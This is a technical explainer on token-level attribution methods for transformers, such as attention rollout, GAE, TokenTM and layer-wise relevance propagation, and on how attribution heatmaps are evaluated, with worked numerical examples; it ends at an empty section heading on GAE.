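# Relevance propagation and token-level attribution in transformers, including methods that account for the MLP layers

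## Tokens, transformer layers and the question of credit

Relevance propagation and token-level attribution are methods for explaining a single prediction of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image classifiers. They give each piece of the input, or token, a number that estimates how much it contributed to the prediction. In a sentence the tokens are words or parts of words, and in a photograph they are small square patches. The methods calculate these numbers by tracing the network's internal computation layer by layer, and they differ mainly in how much of that computation they follow. Researchers first used the attention weights, but every transformer layer has another large part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), and much of the later work concerns how to account for its contribution.

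### From text or image to tokens

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each of which is a vector, a list of numbers of the same fixed length. For text, a program first splits the string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a learned table then turns each piece into a vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation and used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 pieces for English and German.

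Images need a different first step. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches of P by P pixels, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies it by a learned matrix. An image of H by W pixels gives HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The model adds a class token at the front, bringing the total to 197. This token starts with no image content, and the model computes its prediction from the token's final value. The model also adds a learned position vector to each token, because attention alone does not account for order.

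### One layer, step by step

The Vision Transformer updates its tokens z in two moves per layer:

$$z' = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(z')) + z'$$

The base version stacks twelve such layers, with tokens of 768 numbers.

Normalisation comes first. For each token separately, it subtracts the mean of the token's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. The original transformer normalised after each addition instead of before each block. Many current language models normalise before each block and use a simpler operation, RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes this newer layer in full.

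The next step is attention, which runs in several parallel heads. Each head multiplies every normalised token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each pair of tokens i and j, it computes a score by taking the dot product of i's query with j's key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function exponentiates token i's scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights α that sum to 1. The n-by-n table of these weights is the attention map. For each token i, the head then adds up the value vectors using i's weights, and another learned matrix, the output projection, maps the result back to the full token width.

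Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rearranged this computation into a form that matters for everything that follows. Because the value and output matrices are both linear, the head's output for token i is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O$$

The output of an attention head is a weighted sum of transformed tokens. The function f is the same for every token, and the weight α sets only how much of each transformed token enters the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) also separates the attention map, which mixes information across tokens, from the value and output matrices, which act on each token's vector independently.

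The residual connection then adds the token's previous vector to the attention output, so that the layer updates the token and does not replace it. After another normalisation the token enters the MLP layer, which in the original transformer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The inner vector is usually four times as wide as the token, with 3,072 numbers compared with 768 in the base Vision Transformer. That model uses GELU, a smooth variant of the max function. Many recent language models multiply two projections of the token, one of which acts as a gate. A second residual connection adds the MLP's output to the token.

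After the last layer, the model takes the vector of a single token (the class token in an image classifier, or the last token in a GPT-style language model), normalises it once more and multiplies it by a learned matrix. This gives one raw score, called a logit, for each class or vocabulary item. The logit for a word is the dot product of the normalised vector and that word's learned vector. Most of the methods below explain a logit.

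### Why a large weight can mean a small contribution

Normalisation, the residual connections and the MLP layer all work on one token at a time. Row i of the MLP's output depends only on row i of its input, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) writes as [FFN(X)]ᵢ = FFN(xᵢ), where FFN is another name for the MLP. Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between tokens. If a patch of fur in one corner affects the class token, it does so through attention weights somewhere in the network.

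It is tempting to conclude that the attention maps record where the prediction came from. They record the routes, but not what travelled along them. Take a class token that draws on three others, A, B and C, with vectors of only two numbers, and suppose the logit simply reads off the first number. (The residual connection is left out to keep the sum short.)

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Weighted vector | Length | Effect on logit |
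|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 | +0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | (2, 0) | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | (−1, 3) | (−0.10, 0.30) | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (0.37, 0.30) | | 0.37 |

Token A has 70% of the attention but supplies the shortest vector. Token B adds 0.40, slightly more than the whole logit of 0.37. Token C's vector is long, but most of it points in a direction that does not affect the logit, and the rest lowers the logit. Attention weight, vector length and effect on the logit therefore give three different rankings.

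Something like A's case occurs in real models. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a 2018 language model, and compared the attention weights with the lengths of the transformed vectors. Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. The vector lengths explain why. For separator tokens, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the large weights fell on short vectors and the two cancelled. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). The measurement covers what enters one head's output, not the final prediction, and it ignores direction, as the length column above does, but it is enough to rule out reading weights as contributions.

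Depth adds a separate problem, because after a few layers of mixing, the token at position 5 no longer represents word 5 alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out the input words one at a time to score how much each one mattered. The class token's attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with those scores in the first layer, but only between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

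The MLP layer also complicates the assignment of credit, although it moves nothing between tokens. Suppose that B reached the previous layer's MLP as (0, 2) and the MLP added (2, −2), giving (2, 0), the vector in the table. (For simplicity, f leaves vectors as they are.) Without that MLP step, B would have contributed nothing to the logit, which would have been −0.03 instead of 0.37. B's length is 2 before and after, so a normalisation that only fixes lengths would not undo the change. In a real model, the attention weight on B would shift as well, because B's key comes from the same altered vector. The next attention map would show that shift but not the change in what B delivers.

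### Attribution, relevance and conservation

Token attribution estimates how much each input token contributed to a particular prediction. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines the result as one score per input position, signed if the method separates tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it. Colouring the input by these scores gives a heatmap. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on visual explanation, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) caution that a heatmap is a compact view of the evidence and not a complete explanation of the network. Researchers usually remove parts of the input to test whether the heatmap matches what drives the output.

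Relevance is the share of the explained output that a method assigns to a unit, whether the unit is a single number inside a vector, a token or a patch. The term comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, who wanted positive relevance to mean evidence for a class and negative relevance evidence against it. Their central requirement was conservation. If f(x) is the output and $R_d^{(l)}$ the relevance of unit d in layer l, then

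$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_d R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

The rule is that each layer passes on as much relevance as it receives. In the last column of the table, for example, 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.37. In practice, the learned constants (the biases b above) absorb some of the relevance, so the input scores add up to the logit exactly only when all biases are zero.

Conservation alone does not make an attribution correct, as Bach and colleagues acknowledged. They gave a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Applied to the table, it assigns about 0.045 to A, 0.260 to B and 0.065 to C. The total is still 0.37, but C now has positive relevance although it lowered the score. The sharing rules therefore need a justification beyond conservation.

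### Two families of method

One family of methods condenses each layer into an n-by-n matrix and multiplies the matrices together. The product is a contribution map, whose entry (i, j) estimates how much input token j contributed to token i at that depth. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) gives the basic method in current notation. The method averages the attention maps of each layer's heads, adds the identity matrix for the residual connection, multiplies the resulting matrices across layers and takes the class token's row. For the 224-pixel image above, that row has 196 patch scores, which form a 14 by 14 heatmap.

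Abnar and Zuidema started this line of work in 2020 with attention rollout, which leaves out the MLP layers. Rollout also ignores which class is being explained, so its heatmap for "dog" is the same as its heatmap for "cat". In 2021, Chefer and colleagues made the heatmap depend on the class with Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), which weights each attention map by its positive gradients. These gradients measure how strongly a small increase in each attention weight would raise the explained output. They pass back through the later MLP layers, so those layers have some indirect influence, but GAE gives them no matrix of their own.

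*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) introduces TokenTM, a method that measures how the MLP changes each token. An MLP layer has the same form as an attention layer whose map is the identity, since each token draws only on itself. TokenTM therefore gives the layer a diagonal matrix with one entry per token, computed from how much the MLP changed that token's length and direction. Like the MLP, this matrix does not mix tokens, though it can rescale them.

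The other family propagates either the output score or a set of vectors backward through every operation. It began with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP sets the relevance of the output equal to the output itself, then uses a local rule at each operation to distribute relevance to that operation's inputs. Methods in this family keep a value for every component of every token's vector, whereas the matrix methods keep one value per pair of tokens. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early adaptation to transformers, used LRP to rank attention heads and stopped propagating relevance before it reached the input.

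The MLP is hard for this family of methods to handle, even though it processes each token position separately. After attention, the vector at one position is a sum of parts from several input tokens, and the MLP is not linear. If one part adds 3 to a hidden unit's input and another subtracts 2, the unit outputs max(0, 1) = 1. Given each part separately, it would output 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The network does not determine how to divide the 1 between the parts, so the method needs a rule.

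*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the transformer versions of LRP from 2022, including the CP-LRP of Ali and colleagues, applied their rules inside the attention blocks but did not redistribute relevance through the MLP. The first implementation for a complete transformer that Arras and colleagues know of dates from 2023. It and its successors pass relevance through the MLP's activation function unchanged, which is called the identity rule. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also sends relevance back through the attention weights, which CP-LRP had treated as constants.

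ALTI-Logit, a 2023 method by Ferrando and colleagues, falls between the families. It multiplies token-by-token matrices for the attention blocks, but it splits up the actual logit. It credits each MLP layer's output to the layer as a whole, so the token scores omit whatever the input tokens contributed through the MLPs. The token scores add up to the logit only when the MLP layers' scores are included.

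Accounts differ on how well the backward methods conserve relevance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, names rollout and transformer relevance propagation as the two standard choices and states that transformer relevance propagation conserves relevance at each layer. Arras and colleagues, however, note that some LRP variants from 2021 do not conserve relevance within the attention block, and that AttnLRP's rule for the softmax does not strictly conserve it either. Their more specific account is the safer guide, because conservation depends on the rule chosen for each operation.

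Work on both lines continued in 2025 and 2026. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) extended relevance to information about token position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) ran LRP directly on the graph of operations that deep-learning software records, so LRP no longer needs a separate version for each architecture. The method of Jantsch and colleagues (2026) sends the predicted word's learned vector, instead of a score, back through both attention and MLP, and obtains each token's score as a dot product at the input. *LIG* (2026) measures the attention and MLP parts of a layer separately and checks whether their product reproduces the effect of the whole layer. Among the matrix methods, *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) gives more weight to heads whose attention is concentrated on few tokens. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism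 and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (September 2026) returned to the 2021 method and analysed it as a simplified model that keeps attention and the residual connections and drops the rest of the network.

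## How attribution maps are tested and what the tests miss

The correct attribution for a real photograph or sentence isn't known, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. Localisation tests compare the map with an object that people have outlined. Faithfulness tests change the input and compare the map with the resulting change in the model's output. Papers on vision transformers usually report both kinds of test. A map can do well on one and badly on the other.

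Most of the definitions use the following invented example. A picture of a dog consists of four patches (head, body, grass and sky), and a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. An attribution method assigns scores of 0.50 to the head, 0.30 to the body, 0.15 to the grass and 0.05 to the sky.

### Localisation

The usual segmentation test comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They used 4,276 images with outlined objects, marked every pixel above the heatmap's mean as "object" and compared the result with the outline. Three scores follow, and higher is better for each:

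- Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the map and the outline agree.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both mark as object, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over the labelled classes.
- Average precision needs no threshold. It goes through the pixels from the highest score to the lowest and, at each object pixel, takes the share of object pixels so far. The score is the average of those shares.

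In the dog picture the mean is 0.25, so the head and body score above it and the IoU is 1. A second map with scores of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 has the same order and mean, but only the head scores above the mean, so pixel accuracy falls to 0.75 and the object's IoU to 0.5. Average precision is 1 for both maps. Researchers are also free to choose the threshold, and *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) marks the top 60% of entries instead. For text, Chefer and colleagues measured how much the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens of a film review overlapped with the passages that people had marked as supporting the verdict.

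*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Bargal and colleagues, 2016) used a simpler test, the Pointing Game, which checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object, with a margin of 15 pixels, and reports hits as a share of all attempts. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) instead counts every pixel above a threshold, because the original test was too easy to pass. Relevance mass is the share of the whole map's total score that lies inside the object. The first dog map has a mass of 0.8 and the second 0.9, so the second does better on this measure, although it does worse on IoU.

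In all of these tests, a map can land on the object for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC07 photographs, while LRP scored 68.1% on one of their networks. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the baseline scored only 27.7%. They therefore added a harder subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and another category is present. The baseline's score on VOC07 fell to 42.6% on this subset.

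This problem persists in recent tests, so a localisation score means little without a simple baseline such as a fixed or uniform map. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), which extends LRP to newer vision transformers, included a control map that is a fixed Gaussian bump in the middle of the frame. This map had the highest average precision and IoU of anything tested, because the objects in the paper's ImageNet-S images are mostly large and central. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), an August benchmark with the same first author, found that a random point falls inside the object's bounding box about 60% of the time. Grad-CAM, an older method that weights a network's last feature map by gradients, got a perfect 1.00 in the Pointing Game on one transformer, but only 0.51 of its mass lay inside the object's exact outline. On that stricter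 measure, a uniform map scores 0.18, and none of the six methods tested exceeded 0.60.

The opposite error is also possible, since a map can miss the object and still correctly show what the model used. Zhang and colleagues show a map for "sink" that highlights the tap, and count it as a failure. But taps and sinks usually appear together, and if the network recognises sinks partly by their taps, a faithful map should highlight the tap.

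In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) compared four pairs of model and explanation method on photographs of factory defects. A Vision Transformer explained by attention rollout overlapped best with the defects (IoU of 0.24, against 0.10 to 0.14 for the others) but did worst on the faithfulness test, in which they removed the highlighted pixels. Good overlap with the defect therefore did not guarantee faithfulness, but the cause is unclear because the pairs differ in both model and method, and each model had a single training run.

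### Removing patches in order

The standard faithfulness test removes parts of the input in the order given by the map and records the output after each step. Suppose the dog classifier behaves like this:

| Patches removed | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 (head) | 0.90 (sky) |
| 2 | 0.20 (body) | 0.85 (grass) |
| 3 | 0.15 (grass) | 0.70 (body) |
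| 4 | 0.10 (sky) | 0.10 (head) |

The area under each curve (AUC) summarises it. Each step covers a quarter of the image, so joining the points with straight lines gives

$$A_{\text{most}} = 0.25\left(\tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.15 + \tfrac{0.10}{2}\right) \approx 0.41$$

$$A_{\text{least}} = 0.25\left(\tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.70 + \tfrac{0.10}{2}\right) \approx 0.74$$

A good map has a low first area, because the output drops early, and a high second area, because the output stays high as irrelevant patches are removed. Chefer and colleagues call the two versions positive and negative perturbation. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and measured classification accuracy instead of probability. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) still follows this procedure, in steps of 10%.

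Several other scores come from the same kind of curve. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the predicted class's probability. When the most important patches are removed first, a higher AOPC is better, and the falls in the example (0.10, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80) average 0.59. The log-odds score measures the change on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better. Deletion AUC is the first area above, calculated from the predicted class's probability. Insertion AUC starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so higher is better. If both tests use the same blank filling, the insertion curve is the least-important-first curve read backwards, and its area in the example is again 0.74.

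The term "comprehensiveness" refers to different tests in different papers. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, use it for a test that removes the least important pixels first, where lower is better. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, use it for removing the most important tokens, where higher is better. They also measure sufficiency, which is how much confidence the model loses when only the most important tokens are kept, so lower is better.

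### What removal can get wrong

A photograph with grey squares in it is unlike the training images, so the model's output may fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence was removed. Wu and colleagues show a bird image for which removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by a relevance method, raw attention or random scores. All three rankings therefore had high AOPC scores, and Wu and colleagues suggest that unnatural inputs are the likely reason.

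The choice of replacement can even reverse a ranking. Jia and colleagues tested classifiers of semiconductor wafer maps, small grids that show which chips failed. When they replaced pixels with zeros, a Vision Transformer with attention rollout had the best deletion AUC (0.22, where lower is better), and a convolutional network with Grad-CAM had 0.49. When they blurred the pixels instead, the transformer had 0.69 and the convolutional network 0.56. Their defence of zeros is reasonable for this dataset, because zero already means background and blurring a compact defect may leave enough of it for the model to recognise. Ordinary photographs have no pixel value that always means background. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three replacements, which were cutting the token out, setting its attention weights to zero, and substituting a mask token. Averaging makes a result less dependent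 on any one replacement, although all three may still produce inputs unlike the training data.

Redundancy causes a different problem. Leave-one-out removes a single token from the complete input, and researchers often correlate the resulting changes in the model's output with the map's scores. Suppose removing only the dog's head lowers the output for "dog" by 0.10, only the body by 0.02, only the grass by 0.05, and only the sky by nothing. Leave-one-out then ranks the grass above the body. But removing the head and body together lowers the output by 0.70, far more than the sum of their separate effects (0.12), because either one is nearly enough to identify a dog. Removing parts in order does capture this joint effect, but it attributes most of the effect to whichever part is removed second. In the table above, removing the body lowers the output by 0.60 only because the head is already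 gone.

Removing the most important tokens first can also hide errors in the background scores. By the time the grass is removed, the dog is gone and the output is close to its floor, so the grass's score hardly affects the result. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) describes this problem for GAE, which gives positive scores to the background and to objects of competing classes. Removing the most important tokens first cannot expose these errors as long as the scores stay below the target object's, but removing the least important first can. Another method gave a competing zebra negative scores, so the zebra was removed early, and the method did clearly better than GAE on that test while matching it on the other. This is a good reason to report both directions.

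### Testing the sign and the size of scores

Removal curves use only the order of the scores. Two maps with the same ranking get the same areas under the curves, even if one gives the head 50% of the credit and the other 97%. Many evaluations also discard the sign. The August benchmark, for instance, took the absolute value of every score before measuring, so a patch that strongly lowered the prediction looked the same as one that strongly raised it.

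Liu and colleagues designed the faithfulness violation test to check the sign. The test takes the token x* with the largest score in absolute value, w(x*), removes it, and measures the fall in the model's confidence, ΔC. It records a violation when

$$w(x^*)\,\Delta C < 0$$

An input has a violation if a token with a positive score actually worked against the prediction, or if one with a negative score supported it. The result is the share of inputs with a violation, so lower is better.

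The test covered nine explanation methods and eight model architectures, over nine datasets of text and visual questions. All nine methods had some violations. Raw attention had a violation ratio of 0.31 on Yelp reviews, 0.28 on news topics and 0.40 on visual question answering. Multiplying attention by its gradient reduced these to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. The gradient seems to help both by giving the top token the right sign and by picking a better token. Attention weights are never negative, so raw attention fails whenever its top token suppresses the prediction. On Yelp, multiplying by the gradient's sign alone reduced the ratio to 0.16. Multiplying by its absolute value, which adds no sign, reduced the ratio about as much, to 0.15.

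The older measures did not detect these violations. On one transformer, Liu and colleagues compared groups of examples with different shares of violations and found nearly the same sufficiency, comprehensiveness, AUC and rank correlation in each group. However, the violation test checks only one token per input, so a map could pass with the wrong sign on every other token. It also removes only one token at a time, so it can miss a token's effect when other tokens carry the same information.

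Wu and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the developers of TokenTM, turned to the size of the scores. Their Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) sorts the pixels by score and divides them into K equal groups. It then replaces each group on its own with the image's mean value, restoring the others, and records how far the predicted class's probability falls. If $s_i$ is the total score of group i, with the highest group first, then

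$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is +1 if removing group i lowers the probability at least as much as removing group j, and −1 otherwise. Pairs with a larger gap in scores therefore raise or lower the coefficient more. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and averages zero for random scores.

With each dog patch as a group, the six pairwise differences in score add up to 1.50. The single-removal effects of 0.10, 0.02, 0.05 and 0 agree with the map for every pair except body and grass, whose scores differ by 0.15. SaCo is therefore (1.35 − 0.15)/1.50 = 0.80. The body and grass pair disagrees because the body is redundant with the head, so SaCo penalizes the map for a defensible ordering. Removing groups separately means that a group's measured effect doesn't depend on which groups were removed before it, but, like leave-one-out,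 it understates the importance of redundant groups.

The experiments still make a strong case against the older scores. Across ten methods, three datasets and three vision transformers, random heatmaps did about as well as some real methods on AUC, AOPC, log-odds and comprehensiveness, and sometimes better. On SaCo, random heatmaps scored near zero and most real methods scored above zero. SaCo's rankings of individual examples correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those from the older measures, which correlated at 0.48 with one another. Wu and colleagues also found that the order in which pixels are removed can decide the result. Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image, ranked best on the three scores that remove important pixels first and worst on the one that removes unimportant pixels first.

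SaCo is also sensitive to its own settings, including the number of groups (K). With 5 groups, the attention-based method ATTCAT scored 0.32 and ranked sixth of ten. With 20 groups, it scored 0.36 and ranked second, because most of the other methods' scores fell. GAE stayed first, but its score dropped from 0.60 to 0.37. SaCo scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same K.

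### Faithfulness Correlation, completeness and Shapley values

Faithfulness Correlation tries to avoid the problem of order by removing random sets of pixels. For each set, it compares the pixels' total score with the fall in the output. An image's result is the correlation across all sets, and higher is better. The HiLRP paper reports this measure for 118 combinations of model and method. The averages ranged from −0.072 to +0.085, while scores for individual images had a typical standard deviation of 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the measure cannot separate good maps from bad ones on these models. They blame the robustness of modern vision transformers, which often keep their prediction when a relevant region is removed, leaving no change in the output for the scores to correlate with.

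The finding is useful, but attributing it to robustness may be wrong or incomplete. Small pixel sets and few repetitions look at least as likely a cause. The August benchmark reports the same range, so the two papers are probably describing largely the same measurements, and it says that each image was tested with 20 random sets of 224 pixels. That is less than half a percent of a 224 by 224 image, and losing so few pixels would hardly disturb most classifiers. With only 20 sets, correlations between two unrelated quantities scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√19, which is also 0.23. The results were near zero for the convolutional network ResNet-50 as well, so they are not peculiar to transformers.

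The comparison with the spread of single images is also weaker than it sounds, because an average over 100 images varies only a tenth as much as one image. The benchmark's test of whether methods kept a consistent order across its eight models provides a better argument. It found no consistent order for Faithfulness Correlation (p = 0.57) but a clear one for the Pointing Game. The benchmark's conclusion is limited to the settings it used, and the evidence doesn't support a broader one.

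The HiLRP paper proposes two replacement checks. One is completeness, which compares the sum of all relevance with the output it should explain. The completeness error is the difference between the two, often given as a share of the output, and is ideally zero. The paper instead reports their ratio, which is ideally 1. Completeness catches failures that localisation misses. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to newer architectures without rules for their special layers, the map for one model scored 0.98 in the Pointing Game although its relevance added up to 3.08 times the logit. For four other models, the relevance summed to zero, but the maps still hit the object's box 80% to 93% of the time.

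HiLRP's maps summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit at the pixels, which the paper explains by the rule it uses in the first layers. HiLRP therefore avoids the collapse to zero but is often far from complete. Comparisons based on completeness also favor LRP methods, which are designed to achieve it, over most gradient methods, which are not. A complete map can still be wrong, as shown earlier with the rule that splits credit according to absolute size.

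The other check is agreement with Shapley values, which come from game theory and account for redundancy. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that part is added back to the image, taken over many random orders of adding the parts. In the dog example, the grass and sky stay in place, so only the head and body can be added, in two possible orders. The probability is 0.20 with neither, 0.88 with the head alone, 0.80 with the body alone and 0.90 with both. The head adds 0.68 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its value is 0.39. The body adds 0.60 or 0.02, so its value is 0.31, even though removing only the body lowers the probability by just 0.02 and makes it look irrelevant. The two values add up to 0.70, the full increase in probability.

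There are too many orders to try them all, so Nishankar and colleagues estimated Shapley values from 64 sampled orders for each of 50 images, using image segments as the parts, and calculated their rank correlation with each map. The uncertainty, about ±0.06, was small enough to confirm a large gap between HiLRP and Grad-CAM on a model with linear attention (0.42 against 0.08), but not the smaller differences between them on two other models. Estimating Shapley values also requires the model's outputs for images with most of their segments hidden, so the choice of what replaces those segments affects these estimates as much as it affects the removal tests.

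## Multiplying attention maps across layers

Attention rollout tracks how tokens mix through the network by multiplying the attention maps of all the layers. GAE also multiplies the maps, but first weights each one by its gradient. An analysis from September 2026 found that multiplying the maps after this weighting makes almost no difference on a standard vision transformer.

### Rollout, step by step

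Abnar and Zuidema average the heads of each layer into one matrix A and add the identity for the residual connection. They then halve the result, so that its rows still sum to 1, and multiply the matrices of all L layers, with later layers on the left:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}(A_2 + I)\,\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1 + I)$$

The patch scores are the class token's row of R, without the entry for the class token itself.

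Each entry of R sums the weights of all routes from one input token to one final token, and a route's weight is the product of the weights along it.

*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, by Yongjin Cui and Xiaohui Fan, contains a model small enough to work through by hand. It has a class token, two patches and three attention layers with one head each. There are residual connections but no value matrices, normalisation or MLP layers. The table gives each token's attention weights on the class token, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order:

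| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Patch 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Patch 2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |

The class token's row of the rollout is (0.656, 0.183, 0.161), which puts patch 1 ahead of patch 2.

Rollout ranks the two patches in the wrong order, even though the model performs only the steps that rollout follows. The class token starts as (0, 0), patch 1 as (0.01, 0.02) and patch 2 as (0.03, 0.01). The output, 0.0955, is the sum of the two numbers in the class token's final vector. Because the model is linear, we can calculate each patch's contribution exactly. Without the halving, the rollout weights are 1.462 for patch 1 and 1.291 for patch 2. Multiplying them by the sums of the patches' starting numbers, 0.03 and 0.04, gives contributions of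 0.0439 and 0.0516, so patch 2 contributes more. Rollout gets the order wrong because it doesn't take the tokens' contents into account.

Rollout leaves out the transformer's value and output matrices, normalisation and MLP layers, and it does not account for the class being explained. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, which later methods replace with measured weights.

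The original evidence for rollout came mostly from the small verb-number model described earlier. On 2,000 test sentences, the last layer's rollout had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word. This was far higher than for raw attention in the same layer, but only slightly higher than the 0.69 for raw attention in the first layer. With input gradients as the reference, rollout scored 0.54 and first-layer attention 0.53. On a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, rollout reached only 0.13 in the last layer and raw attention 0.09.

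Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. They also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow from each input. It did about as well as rollout or slightly better, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Both methods need an adjustment for GPT-style models. Tokens in these models can draw only on themselves and earlier tokens, so the multiplication favours the start of the text.

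### Why rollout loses detail with depth

Rollout's matrices have non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1, and multiplying many such matrices tends to make the rows alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

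The value of κ is 1 if two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. In the three-token example, it is 0.60 after the first layer and 0.16 after the third. Biccari and colleagues proved that when κ is small, every row is close to the average row, differing from it by a total of less than 2κ.

They then trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient of the rollout, averaged over the test set, fell from 0.17 at 3 layers to 0.00076 at 11 and 0.0000015 at 20, while predictive accuracy hardly changed.

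Most of this decline probably comes from the way rollout is built. If all tokens in a layer had the same attention row, only the halved identity would keep them apart, and κ would be exactly 1/2 per layer. That gives 0.125 after 3 layers and 0.00000095 after 20, not far below the measured values. The decline isn't inevitable, however. The general bound is

$$\kappa(R) \le \prod_{l=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1+\kappa(A_l)\bigr)$$

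and it guarantees a fall towards zero only if the coefficients of the attention maps stay below some fixed value under 1. Softmax keeps each one below 1 but doesn't provide such a limit for all layers.

When the rows converge, the class token's row is nearly the same as any other, so a heatmap made from it shows how much attention each patch attracts in general and little that is specific to the class token. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) extended the measurements to image models. For DINOv2, a family of self-supervised vision transformers, the rollout averaged over 512 images had a coefficient of 0.093 and 0.075 for the two 12-layer versions and 0.0022 for the 24-layer version. Averaging over images can only lower the coefficient, so rollouts of single images may keep more detail.

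The tokens of the 24-layer model don't become alike in the same way. Its patch features work well for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth, which would be impossible if all patches had the same vector. Rola therefore treats the near-collapse as a limitation of rollout, not a property of the model. Something that rollout omits must keep the tokens distinct, but the measurements don't show whether it is the value matrices, the MLP layers, normalisation or the model's learned weights on its residual branches.

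### GAE: weighting each map by its gradient

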